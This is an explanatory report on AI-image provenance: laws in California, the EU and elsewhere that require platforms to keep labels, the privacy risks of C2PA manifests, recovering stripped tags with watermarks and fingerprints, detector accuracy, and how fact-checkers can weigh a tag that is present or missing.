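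According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), any company whose generator has more than a million monthly visitors or users has had to put a hidden disclosure in its images since 2 August 2026. Where technically feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must give the company, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. Camera makers must offer a similar disclosure, switched on by default, in devices first produced for sale in California from 2028.

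A "large online platform" is a social network, file-sharing service, mass messaging service or stand-alone search engine that has more than two million unique monthly users and distributes content to people who did not help make it. The definition does not include newspaper websites or the content delivery networks that resize their pictures, although both strip a great deal of metadata.

The final text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a page from a legislation tracker. From 1 January 2027 each large platform must:

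- detect whether any provenance data comes with the content it distributes;
- tell users clearly whether that data identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or captured by a camera, and name the AI system or device;
- let users inspect the data, by showing it, linking to a page that does, or offering the data as a download;
- refrain from knowingly stripping the data or a digital signature, as far as technically feasible.

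The ban on stripping tags covers content "uploaded to, distributed on, or downloaded from" the platform. The 2025 wording, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, mentioned only uploading and distribution. The addition of downloads addresses images that lose their labels when someone saves and reposts them.

An earlier version of AB 853 allowed a platform to satisfy the inspection rule by letting users download the content with its data attached. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, groups representing copyright owners said this would make piracy easier. The final version therefore lets users download only the provenance data, in a format they cannot easily attach to unrelated content. A signed manifest comes close to meeting that condition by design because its hash will not match another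 picture, but an unsigned XMP label does not because anyone can paste it into any file.

### What California's rules leave open

The California law protects "system provenance data", which means data about the device, system or service that made the content, or about its authenticity. This excludes anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular user, and platforms need not keep or display personal information. A platform can therefore continue to remove geotags but must stop removing AI labels. Facebook took a similar approach to copyright fields in 2019, when it kept some metadata and deleted the rest.

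Removing an image's location while keeping the label in a signed tag is difficult, because deleting the coordinates normally breaks the hard binding. Even if the platform kept all the protected data, the tag would fail validation unless the platform re-signed the image.

The law does not specify whether a broken tag counts as a stripped one. A platform could argue that it removed nothing. The attorney general could reply that the law requires the platform's interface to indicate AI content "reliably", and that a broken tag can't support that. No court has had reason to rule on this, since the duty has not yet taken effect.

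"Knowingly" and "technically feasible" are also open to dispute. Resizing software often drops metadata by default, so a platform might say it didn't know the tags were being removed. That defence looks weak for any company that Indicator or the *Washington Post* has already asked about its labels. Re-signing altered images is possible, since Cloudflare does it for resized images when customers turn on the option, and Google Photos does it for edited ones. A platform that makes many copies of billions of pictures could still say that signing every copy is impractical, which may be true for thumbnails.

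The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue to collect it. An early draft of AB 2713 would have raised the amount to $5,500, but later drafts dropped the increase (CalMatters, 2026). For a large platform, the total is small if a court counts one faulty system as one violation, but very large if it counts every image.

### The EU's rules

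Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies mainly to the companies that make and use AI systems. Makers of generators, which the Act calls providers, must mark their output in a machine-readable way. Businesses and organizations that use AI, which it calls deployers, must disclose deepfakes. The article does not require platforms to keep tags on pictures that other people upload.

According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, these duties began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Young and colleagues put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

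The code of practice sets out how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. Companies that sign can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't have to convince national authorities that their own methods are good enough. The European Commission (2026) lists about 190 organizations that had signed by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. TikTok, Pinterest and X are not on the list, which is still open.

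The code asks providers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark. It does not name C2PA, but IPTC considers C2PA the only existing technology that meets the code's description of the signed metadata. Meta AI's unsigned label, which LinkedIn and YouTube missed in March, would not be enough. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presents the decision as consistent with Meta's labelling work since 2024. Signing the code also commits Meta to adding the signed tags that its generator lacked.

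The code also has a narrow rule against removing marks. Signatories agree to keep existing marks, where feasible, when someone uses a marked picture as input to their AI system. If a user uploads a Google image to Meta AI for editing, Meta should keep Google's mark. If the same user posts the image on Instagram, the rule doesn't apply, because Instagram is only hosting it.

Providers must also offer the public a free way to check whether their systems made an image. At present, a fact-checker may have to try each company's tool in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must have either a common way to send a query to the right detector or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use. The result of a check should include any further information found in the watermark or metadata.

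EU law does put some pressure on platforms through the Digital Services Act. According to Young and colleagues, the Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, including deceptive AI content, and the Commission named provenance as a key measure in its guidance on elections. The Act leaves far more to the platform's judgment than California's list of duties does.

### China, India and South Korea

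China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-made media, were among the earliest. According to Young and colleagues, providers must mark AI-generated or AI-edited content, keep logs and conspicuously label anything that might mislead the public. The rules also forbid anyone from deleting, altering or hiding the labels. California's ban is narrower, covering only knowing removal by large platforms. China's newer labelling measures, in force since September 2025, also require platforms to check uploaded files for an AI label in the metadata and to alert users when they find one.

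Under the draft Indian rules that Young and colleagues summarized in January 2026, large social platforms would ask users to declare whether an upload was synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label confirmed cases. By March, Indicator listed India among the places that had approved label rules or were about to enforce them. Platforms could check a declaration by reading an image's signed tag, although a missing tag would not show that the user had told the truth.

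South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when AI has produced a realistic image, voice or video. Like Article 50 of the EU AI Act, it puts the duty on the company that supplies the AI.

### The case for keeping tags

People who want platforms to keep tags argue that voluntary promises have failed. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that its March results confirmed this. He has an interest in that conclusion, but the results support it fairly well, because five platforms had promised labels and none labelled more than about two thirds of files from three cooperating companies. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, said the platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will.

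Advocates also expect labels to help. In Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law*, the policy analyst Grace Gedye presents the 2025 law as protection against scams and misinformation. According to The Washington Post, Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated was an effective way to tell people it was fake.

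None of this requires the tag to stay in the file, since a platform could read it and show a label. But a short label leaves out details. Young and colleagues want platforms to let users download the complete manifest or explore it with other tools, because it can show where in a picture someone made an edit. An "AI-modified" label could refer to a removed dust speck or a swapped face. With the manifest, a journalist can tell the difference without relying on the platform's summary.

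When a platform keeps a tag, the tag also survives reposting. As long as every platform strips tags, each new upload starts with no history, so even a platform that labels images carefully benefits little from other platforms' labeling.

In January 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its Australian counterpart published guidance on "Durable Content Credentials", which add a watermark and a fingerprint so that software can recover a lost manifest. If that works reliably, it matters less whether a platform keeps the metadata.

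### The case against lasting tags

A tag that stays with a file wherever it goes can also identify people. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, by the human rights organization WITNESS, describes a documentary filmmaker whose editing software supports C2PA because her distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country during installation. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. When she films managers confronting workers who are organizing without official recognition and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, the file contains her name.

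The scenario is invented, but it resembles the familiar case of someone posting a photo without noticing its geotag. In a post about the WITNESS report on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) also compares the scenario with the metadata in people's photos. Platforms that strip metadata often protect people from this mistake. Rules that make platforms keep tags would weaken that protection unless the rules separate personal data from the rest.

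In principle, California's rules separate personal information from system data. Platforms do not have to keep personal information, and the ban on stripping covers only data that cannot reasonably be linked to a user. But to delete the filmmaker's name from a signed manifest, a platform has to redact the assertion and sign the result. Otherwise it must either leave her name in the file or remove the whole tag, including the system data that the law protects. Platform rules would not have helped the filmmaker, who sent her clip directly to the group, but better defaults in the editing software would have.

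WITNESS also warns that a government could collect an activist photographer's published work and use the times, places and device details in the manifests to map months of movements, even if no single file seemed sensitive. This is a problem for California's definition, which considers whether a piece of data can be linked to a user. A camera model and capture time that can't be linked to a user in one photograph may become linkable across 300.

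Governments could misuse the system more directly. The C2PA specification lets tools require identity information, so a state could make journalists register before their pictures carry recognized credentials, without changing the standard. Viewers may also be exposed, because checking a tag can leave a record of who looked at which image.

WITNESS generally supports AI transparency rules and, according to Masnick, took part in drafting the EU's code. When it announced its report, WITNESS said that provenance technology could strengthen trust in digital content but needed safeguards against these risks. The EU's code partly addresses this by encouraging signatories to leave private information out of the AI record and to store anything a user asks to include separately.

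The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 technical review, raises similar concerns, drawing on C2PA's own documents. C2PA's specifications call for creators to be able to opt in and to remove some sensitive data, but the review points out that a company's product can override those choices and that some types of data cannot be removed. In its own study of possible harms, C2PA accepts that removed information "may still be accessible" in some cases and that state actors might abuse the system. The review also notes that a missing tag can count against a picture, which puts pressure on people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

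These arguments apply much more strongly to photographs, whose tags may record where a person was and when, than to generated images. An AI image's tag mainly records which company's system made it, and the private part is likely to be the prompt or an account name. A platform could keep the generator's name on every AI image without exposing anyone if the generator put nothing personal in the manifest.

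### Forged labels and weak standards

Young and colleagues, at Microsoft, raise a different objection, that requiring platforms to display provenance data may spread forgeries with an official-looking label. California's law covers any provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from a standards body. That includes IPTC and EXIF metadata, which anyone can edit.

For example, someone could change the EXIF date on a genuine photograph of a disaster so that it appears to show an event from years ago. A platform that displayed unsigned metadata would show the false date, while one that ignored it would show no date. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results, which normally means a valid manifest, and clearly mark anything weaker.

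They wrote in January 2026, before California revised its text, but the revision didn't remove the problem. The final law exempts only data that doesn't comply or interoperate with widely adopted specifications, so it still covers an unsigned Digital Source Type, which complies with one. Two requirements help a little. The platform's interface must indicate AI content "reliably", which a platform could cite as a reason to distrust unsigned labels. It must also tell users whether the content has a digital signature, so a viewer who understands signatures could discount an unsigned label, though most viewers won't know to do so.

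Microsoft has a stake in this advice because it helped found C2PA and owns LinkedIn. In the March audit, LinkedIn read only signed tags and so missed every image from Meta AI, which shows a drawback of the advice. Instagram appeared to read only the unsigned label, which anyone can forge.

Other critics doubt the signed tags themselves. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the C2PA specifications are inadequate for verifying media. In Rubinlake's summary of their work, the standard fails to meet its own claimed security goals, and relying on it too early could mislead policymakers. Rubinlake also cites a commentary from the research organization RAND, "Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security", for the view that such systems should not promise more security than they can deliver. Neither California's law nor the EU's code names C2PA, but no other standard for signed images comes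 close to fitting their requirements, so its weaknesses would also weaken the legal rules.

These criticisms are a good reason to describe a signed tag modestly, as a record of who signed what, but not to prefer unsigned labels, which have no security at all. Ignoring unsigned labels should also matter less as more generators sign their output, which the EU's code now expects. Once Meta AI's images carry valid manifests, a platform that reads only signed tags will miss few labels from the large companies. It will still miss honest labels from small developers who can't afford certificates, and a platform could reasonably show those labels with a note that nobody has verified them.

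## How to recover a tag that has been stripped

Stripping deletes the manifest from the file, but a copy stored elsewhere survives. To recover the tag, a checker has to use the picture to find that copy. C2PA calls the link between the two a soft binding. It can be an invisible watermark or a fingerprint and, unlike a hard binding, it can still work after the file's bytes have changed.

### Preparing the image

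Most of the work comes before publication. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes these steps for the software that makes or edits the image:

1. It hides a watermark in the pixels, with a short identifier and a pointer to the place that will store the manifest.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the picture.
3. It adds the identifier and the fingerprint to the manifest, next to the statements about the image's origin.
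4. It signs the manifest.
5. It embeds the manifest in the file and stores a second copy in an online repository.

The watermark holds only an identifier because it has very little room. TrustMark, the watermark Adobe uses, hides 100 bits in a picture, while a 30,000-byte manifest has 240,000 bits. In the setting tested in the October 2026 benchmark *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, 61 of the 100 bits hold the identifier and most of the rest correct errors.

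The watermark has to be added first because it changes the pixels, which would invalidate a hash computed earlier. It can also change the fingerprint. In the benchmark, after a TrustMark watermark was added, 62% of the pictures no longer matched their original fingerprints under the ISCC Image-Code, an open international standard. When a repository stored those original fingerprints, searches found only 19% of altered copies, compared with 47% when it stored fingerprints of the watermarked versions. The watermark hardly affected PDQ, a fingerprint from Meta.

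The manifest records which algorithm produced the soft binding. C2PA recommends that signers choose from its list of approved algorithms, which had 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints in mid-September 2026.

### Looking up the manifest

To check a picture that has lost its tag, software reads the identifier from the watermark, finds the manifest in the repository, and compares the fingerprint in the manifest with one computed from the picture. This comparison can catch a misread identifier or a watermark that someone copied from another image. Finally, the software verifies the signature.

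C2PA has a standard interface for the lookup, so a program can query any participating repository in the same way. The program can send a watermark or fingerprint value, or upload the picture for the service to analyse. The service returns the identifiers of any matching manifests, up to ten by default. The program then requests a manifest by its identifier and receives it along with the earlier manifests in the same store. Programs can also check which algorithms a service supports.

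Adobe runs a working version of this system, which its *CAI Soft binding resolution API* documents for developers. A program reads the identifier with TrustMark's decoder, which is free software. It then sends the picture and the identifier to Adobe's server, along with an API key that identifies the developer's account. The request also names Adobe's fingerprint method, so the server can search by the picture's appearance and use the watermark as a hint. The server returns the manifest's identifier and its download address. Adobe's website can also display the recovered manifest.

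Recovery could also help a newspaper whose pictures pass through software that cannot sign manifests. In C2PA's example, a company adds a watermark when a freelancer's photograph arrives and stores the manifest in its own repository. Older production tools then strip the tag. At the last stage, newer software reads the watermark, retrieves the manifest and lists it as an ingredient in a new signed manifest. Readers receive a valid tag, and the company does not depend on an outside repository.

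### What must already be in place

A stripped tag can be recovered only if someone has already watermarked the image or registered its fingerprint. Fingerprints are more flexible than watermarks because an archive can register pictures it published years ago without altering them. The benchmark's researchers estimated that computing PDQ fingerprints for a million images would cost about $1.29, not counting decoding the files.

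An identifier also becomes useless once the company that stored the matching record shuts down its repository, whereas an embedded manifest travels with the picture. Young and colleagues say the industry still needs to work out best practices for these repositories, including whether to combine them into one central collection.

The checker must also be able to read the particular watermark. A program that can read only TrustMark will find nothing in a picture with another company's mark, and the result will look the same as for a picture with no mark.

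Some people will not want a copy of the tag online. The Content Authenticity Initiative gives the example of a photojournalist who, for privacy, prefers to keep the tag attached from camera to publisher, with nothing stored on a server. Even a fingerprint can reveal something about a picture. The benchmark's researchers trained a program to turn fingerprints back into thumbnails, and some showed recognizable colours, layouts and types of object. They recommend that services keep the raw fingerprints private.

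### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues at Microsoft worked out how much confidence each possible result deserves. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company generates and signs the image on secure servers, uses a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, and keeps databases that link all three.

An attached manifest can match the picture, fail to match it or be missing. The watermark check has five possible results. The watermark may lead to a stored manifest whose hash matches the picture, to one whose hash doesn't match, or to no stored manifest. The checker may also fail to detect a watermark or be unable to run the check. The fingerprint check has five similar results. Allowing for attacks and errors, the researchers counted 60 combinations that could occur.

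Only 20 of them gave high confidence that the file was the one the company signed and that nobody had changed the company's statements about it. All 20 depended on one of two routes:

- The file has a valid manifest, and its hash matches the picture.
- The watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the picture.

Both routes need a matching hash and do not rely on the fingerprint. If the watermark leads to a manifest whose hash does not match, Young and colleagues class the result as low confidence. They rank a fingerprint match alone even lower. They would leave such results to investigators, who can compare the pictures.

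The second route can recover a stripped tag, but only if the program that removed the manifest changed nothing else that the hash covers. A tool that deletes only the APP11 segments from a JPEG could meet that condition. Most large social platforms do not, because they re-encode pictures.

After an ordinary upload, a recovered tag can show where an image came from but cannot prove that it is unchanged. In the benchmark, researchers edited parts of 500 product photographs and searched for the originals with SSCD, a fingerprint trained to recognize copies. SSCD still matched 99% of the pictures in which the edit covered 1% of the area, which is enough space to change a name on a sign.

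If a repository keeps the original picture as well as the manifest, software can line up the original with the later copy and highlight the differences. In the benchmark, this worked well for replaced text and less well when an AI tool had filled in part of the picture, because a good fill on a plain background changes few pixels.

The weakness matters less for AI images than for photographs. If a recovered manifest records that a model generated the whole picture, that label is still useful after compression or cropping, because the picture is still AI-generated. For a news photograph, the main question is often whether someone altered it, and a recovered tag does not show that.

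### Compression, cropping and screenshots

The October benchmark is the most detailed recent test of open watermarks and fingerprints. Its researchers work for a company that develops provenance software but did not make any of the methods they tested. They put product photographs from Amazon through 35 simulated changes and searched for the originals in a registry of 98,985 images. TrustMark's identifier survived in 62% of the altered copies. DINOv2, the best fingerprint that a company could freely use, identified 61%. At least one of the two worked for 69%.

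Those percentages average mild changes with severe ones, such as pasting the picture onto another photograph, so they do not predict how often recovery works after a normal upload. Results for individual changes are more useful:

| Change | TrustMark watermark | DINOv2 fingerprint | PDQ fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | identifier recovered from every image | nearly always found the original | nearly always found the original |
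| Width and height halved | survived | nearly always found the original | nearly always found the original |
| Crop keeping 70% of the width and height | failed | found 91% | found none |
| Picture placed inside a screenshot layout | failed | found 4% at most | found none |

The watermark results for the first three changes come from a separate set of 85 images. The fingerprint results count how often the right original ranked first in the search, before the researchers applied a cut-off to limit false matches, so a working service would find fewer originals.

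The watermark and the fingerprint also failed on different pictures, which is the main argument for using both. TrustMark was more robust to added noise, text and emoji, while DINOv2 was more robust to borders and a five-degree rotation.

The benchmark's screenshot results seem to contradict C2PA's example of a watermark that survives a screenshot of an AI image, but the benchmark tested a different case. Its picture was only one part of a larger image, as when someone captures a whole phone screen with menus and captions around a post. A screenshot trimmed to the picture's edges is closer to a resized copy, which both methods handle well, so it is worth cropping a screenshot to the picture before checking it.

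Some watermarks survive cropping much better than TrustMark. The Watermark Anything Model (WAM) kept 96% of its bits when only the central quarter of the picture remained. But it hides only 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion identifiers, and the largest AI companies make more images than that. A watermark that holds a longer identifier is generally less robust or easier to see.

### False matches

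A checker can also find a watermark that isn't there. In the benchmark, TrustMark's detector reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. An image counted as a false positive if the detector was wrong about any of four versions of it. These errors happen because TrustMark's error correction can turn the random bits in an unmarked image into what looks like a valid code. Adobe's service uses the variant with the lowest rate, but its sample code selects a different error-correction setting from the benchmark's.

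The researchers got no false matches when they also required the decoded bits to match the expected identifier. A "watermark found" result alone is therefore weak evidence from a detector like this. The checker should look up the identifier and confirm that it has a record describing the same picture.

With fingerprints, the risk of a false match grows with the size of the registry. At the cut-off used for the 61% result, DINOv2 wrongly matched 180 of 26,820 altered pictures that were not in the registry, or about 0.7%. To keep the rate near 1% with ten million images in the registry, a service would need a cut-off about a hundred times stricter, which would miss more genuine copies.

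Near-duplicates make fingerprint matching harder. When the researchers counted recoloured versions of one product design as different pictures, every fingerprint's success rate fell below 24%. AI generators may pose the same problem, because they often produce several similar pictures from one prompt, each with its own manifest.

Published false-positive rates can also be too low. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) examined seven methods with cut-offs meant to give a rate of 1%. On 500 new images, the actual rates ranged from 0.8% to 3.4%. At 3.4%, a platform that checked a million genuine photographs would wrongly flag 34,000.

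### Tests on real platforms

Most tests simulate what platforms do to pictures instead of uploading them. *SpecGuard* (2025), which introduces a watermark of that name, reports that close to 99% of the watermark's hidden bits survived sharing on platforms including X and Instagram. The developers were testing their own method, and that figure does not measure how often the detector would find a watermark in an unmarked picture.

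Recovering 99% of a watermark's bits is not always enough to look up a manifest. In the October benchmark, the PixelSeal watermark kept 98.8% of its bits after JPEG compression at the lighter setting, but all 256 bits were correct in only 32% of the images. The 98.8% was enough to confirm an identifier the checker already expected. A checker who starts with an unknown picture needs the whole identifier, or a watermark with error correction.

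When nobody added a watermark or stored a manifest, software may still be able to tell which model made an image. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* describes a method that looks for traces left by the part of a model that turns its internal data into pixels. In tests on pictures retrieved from Facebook, Telegram and WeChat, the method ranked an image from the right model above one from another source 86% to 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best when it also had sample images from the competing models. The method needs access to part of the model, so an outsider can use it on openly released models but not on most commercial ones. It also gives only a likely source, without the date, edits or signature that a manifest would contain.

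### SynthID

Google's SynthID is the most widely used invisible watermark for AI images. PPC Land reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with it by May 2026. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues explain in *SynthID-Image* (2025) that a separate program adds the watermark after the model has finished the picture, so it works with any generator, which makes it easier for other companies to adopt.

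In Google's own tests, a version of SynthID for outside partners beat the other watermarks tested on both picture quality and robustness. The researchers set every detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, far lower than that of TrustMark's built-in detector in the October benchmark. The two sets of results cannot be compared directly because the October benchmark covered only openly available methods and did not include SynthID.

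Google's public checkers report whether they find a SynthID watermark in an image. Finding one shows that a participating company's AI made or edited the image but, unlike Adobe's system, does not recover the lost manifest. InfoQ (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it uses both methods because SynthID can preserve a signal when the metadata is gone, while C2PA metadata provides more detail. SynthID's simple signal also has the practical advantage that nobody has to store a record for each image.

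Access to Google's SynthID detector has widened quickly. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a checking website in May 2025, which Google tested with journalists and media professionals. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the company is now opening the detector to everyone. It covers images, video and audio from Google and from partners including OpenAI and Nvidia, with Apple to follow. People can also upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it (Google, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*), and Google has added checks to Search and Chrome. To check thousands of pictures automatically, a newsroom or platform needs Google's programming interface, and in May 2026 organizations had to register for early access to it.

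OpenAI's own checker looks for both SynthID and C2PA metadata but accepts only still images and audio, according to EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union publication.

A negative result from any of these tools proves little, because the picture may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* adds that a very simple picture may not have enough detail to hold the watermark, and that a small AI edit may not leave a detectable watermark.

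### Deliberate removal

A determined person can remove an invisible watermark, and AI editing can erase one unintentionally. Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. In January 2026 they noted that California's law required hidden disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible, a standard they consider unachievable for now. Soft bindings are much better suited to the more common case, in which a website strips the tag because its software never copied it.

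### Why a stripped geotag is harder to recover

EXIF has no equivalent of this system. Phones do not hide an identifier in the pixels that links to a stored copy of the camera data, and no public repository holds such copies. Once a site has deleted a photo's geotag, the tag cannot be recovered from the downloaded picture.

The original file is usually still on the photographer's phone, and a platform may keep the photo's coordinates in its own records, as Kaspersky found when its testers requested their Facebook data. A reverse image search sometimes turns up an earlier copy with its EXIF data intact. Otherwise, the location has to be estimated from clues in the picture, such as landmarks, street signs or the shape of a coastline. The estimate may be very good, but it does not restore the camera's record.

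Sixty bits are enough to store a latitude and longitude to within a few centimetres, so a set of coordinates could replace TrustMark's identifier. But the location would then be stored in the pixels, where the photographer couldn't see it or easily delete it.

Recovery can also undo a deletion that protected someone's privacy. If a camera or editing program has stored a manifest containing the GPS position in a public repository, a stranger can use the watermark to retrieve the location even after a platform has stripped every geotag from the file. Anyone who sets up recovery for photographs should leave the location out of the stored manifest unless the photographer has agreed to publish it.

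## How to judge an image by the tag it carries or lacks

By the time a fact-checker or moderator sees an image, several people have usually posted, saved or forwarded it, and some of the evidence about its origin may be gone. The remaining evidence bears on separate questions, such as who signed the file, whether an AI model made the picture and whether the caption is true. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review from Tencent's WeChat AI group, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recommend taking one narrow claim at a time and asking which evidence is relevant to it.

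### The order of work

1. Get the earliest copy. Ask the sender for the original file, sent as a document or copied by cable, and run a reverse image search for older postings. Keep the file exactly as it arrived and work on a duplicate.
2. Open the file in at least two validators. Write down each program's version, the date, the result and whether the program checked for revoked certificates.
3. Read the unsigned metadata with ExifTool, including the EXIF date, camera and location, the credits and the Digital Source Type.
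4. Look for an invisible watermark with the tools that Google, OpenAI and Adobe offer. If a watermark leads to a stored manifest, retrieve it.
5. Weigh the findings against each claim about the picture, and record what is still unknown.

Finding the earliest copy comes first because the other checks depend on what the file still contains. The watermark search is still needed when the validators find no problems, because a watermark can contradict a valid tag. Two validators may share a weakness, for example if both use the same software library. Jia and colleagues advise treating signals with a common source or flaw as a single piece of evidence.

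In one example, a newsroom receives a viral video with no credentials. Detection software flags parts worth a closer look, and reporters trace the source and compare any surviving records with the claimed place and time. The reporters may establish which device recorded the clip and still not know whether the caption is right, so the newsroom's notes should record the two conclusions separately.

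The evidence needed also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Jia and colleagues would accept a weak signal for sending a picture to human review. They want stronger evidence before a platform limits a post's reach or income, and the strongest before anyone makes a public accusation. A moderator with thousands of pictures can therefore automate the validator, metadata and watermark checks, and trace earlier copies only when the decision could hurt someone.

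### What each finding supports

A valid tag shows that a particular signer vouched for this file and that nobody has since changed the bytes its hash covers. People checking an image should look for the word "trusted" as well as "valid", because anyone can produce a valid manifest.

How far to trust a signed statement depends on its content and who signed it. An AI company that labels its own output has little reason to lie. A camera's record that it took a photograph is weaker evidence, because the owner controls the camera and can tamper with it. Young and colleagues consider high confidence unattainable when a conventional offline camera adds the record, and they want manufacturers to build secure enclaves (protected areas of the hardware) into their devices. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, signing certificates can reflect how secure the device is.

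A broken tag shows that the file and the manifest no longer match, usually because a website re-encoded the picture. If the signature is intact and the manifest includes a thumbnail, the checker can still compare the thumbnail with the picture. A different face or scene points to editing or to a manifest taken from another image. A matching thumbnail suggests ordinary re-encoding, though it is too small to reveal a changed word on a sign.

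An unsigned tag shows only that some person or program wrote a value into the file, so EXIF camera data doesn't prove that a camera took the picture. An AI label in the XMP block of a harmless illustration is probably honest, because nobody gains from faking it. The same label on a photograph that embarrasses a politician needs support from another source, such as the original file.

Jia and colleagues point out that a missing tag may never have existed or may have been lost on the way, and they would distinguish both cases from a tag that is present but no longer valid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent".

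If an image has no tag or watermark, a checker can still run an AI detector, a program that estimates from the pixels whether a model made the image. The score can justify a closer look, but it can't settle the question. In a comparison by Jia and colleagues, the detector DRCT was 89.6% accurate overall on one benchmark but only 64.3% accurate on re-digitized images.

### What a missing tag is worth

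A missing tag is not always completely silent. Its value depends on how many AI images get a tag and how many tags survive. Suppose that *p* is the share of AI images in a set, *t* is the share of those images that received a tag, and *s* is the share of tags that reach the checker in usable form. If real photographs never carry an AI tag, then:

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{no tag}) = \frac{p(1 - ts)}{p(1 - ts) + (1 - p)}$$

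Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3,000 of 10,000 images are AI-made and the rest are real photographs. If 70% of the AI images were tagged, 2,100 had a tag at the start, and if 10% of those tags survive, 210 are left. Of the 9,790 images without a tag, 2,790 are AI-made, or 28.5%. That is close to the 30% share among all the images, so a missing tag is almost no evidence that an image is real.

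| AI images that received a tag | Tags that survive | Chance that an untagged image is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 28.5% |
| 70% | 95% | 12.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 95% | 29.0% |

Better survival more than halves the figure, from 28.5% to 12.6%. To reach 4.0%, nearly every generator must also tag its images.

The last row describes images that people post to deceive. They can choose a generator that adds no tag or delete the tag before posting. If only 5% of such images ever had a tag, the figure stays at 29.0% even when platforms keep 95% of tags. Platforms that keep more tags would therefore help viewers recognize ordinary AI images but would do little to expose deliberate fakes.

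Survival also multiplies over several uploads. If an image passes through three platforms, the share of tags left at the end is:

$$s = s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3$$

Each factor is measured only on images whose tags were still usable when they reached that platform. If images pass through three platforms that each keep 95% of tags, 85.7% of the tags survive, and after ten such platforms 59.9% do. If two platforms keep 95% and a third keeps 10%, only 9.0% survive, so one platform that removes most tags can cause nearly all of the loss.

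A missing tag can be stronger evidence in the earliest copy of an image than in a later one. Suppose that 95% of AI images received a tag and that the careless platform came last. A checker who has only the final copy, with no tag, should put the chance that the image is AI-made at 28.2%. If the checker also finds the copy from before the last upload and it has no tag, the chance falls to 5.8%.

Some real photographs carry an AI tag. If 1% of them do, and 70% of AI images do, then about 97% of the tagged images in the original set are AI-made. But in a set where only 1% of the images are AI-made, with the same tagging rates, 59% of the tagged images would be real photographs. Platforms whose users post mostly genuine pictures should expect this problem.

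### Real photographs with an AI label

In 2024, photographers complained that Meta's new "Made with AI" label appeared on real pictures after minor retouching. Meta hurriedly changed the wording to "AI Info", according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people respond to AI labels.

The tag in a photograph with a small AI edit may be accurate, but a platform misleads viewers if it turns that tag into a label suggesting that a model made the whole picture. Meta's softer wording avoids that suggestion but gives viewers no quick way to tell a retouched photograph from a generated one.

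A checker can usually settle this by checking whether the manifest's list of actions begins with "created" or "opened". Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show which part of a picture was edited and, where possible, thumbnails of the source pictures. They see this as a defence against "reversal" attacks, in which someone makes genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine.

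### An AI image with a camera's signature

The Nikon Z6 III produced the opposite error. In August 2025 Nikon released firmware that let the camera sign its pictures, which Nikon said would let users "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera". Days later the photographer Adam Horshack found that a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode let the camera sign a picture taken by another camera that had no certificate.

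Horshack then used the flaw to put a genuine signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of it on a screen.

Nikon suspended the service in September 2025. This stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing if their owners kept them disconnected from Nikon's cloud service. Nikon then told users that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued, Horshack's and honest photographers' alike, and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

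### Revoked certificates

An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, but this works only if validators check for revocation. PetaPixel reports that C2PA's software could run this check but that the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, the signed pictures failed. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to run the check by default.

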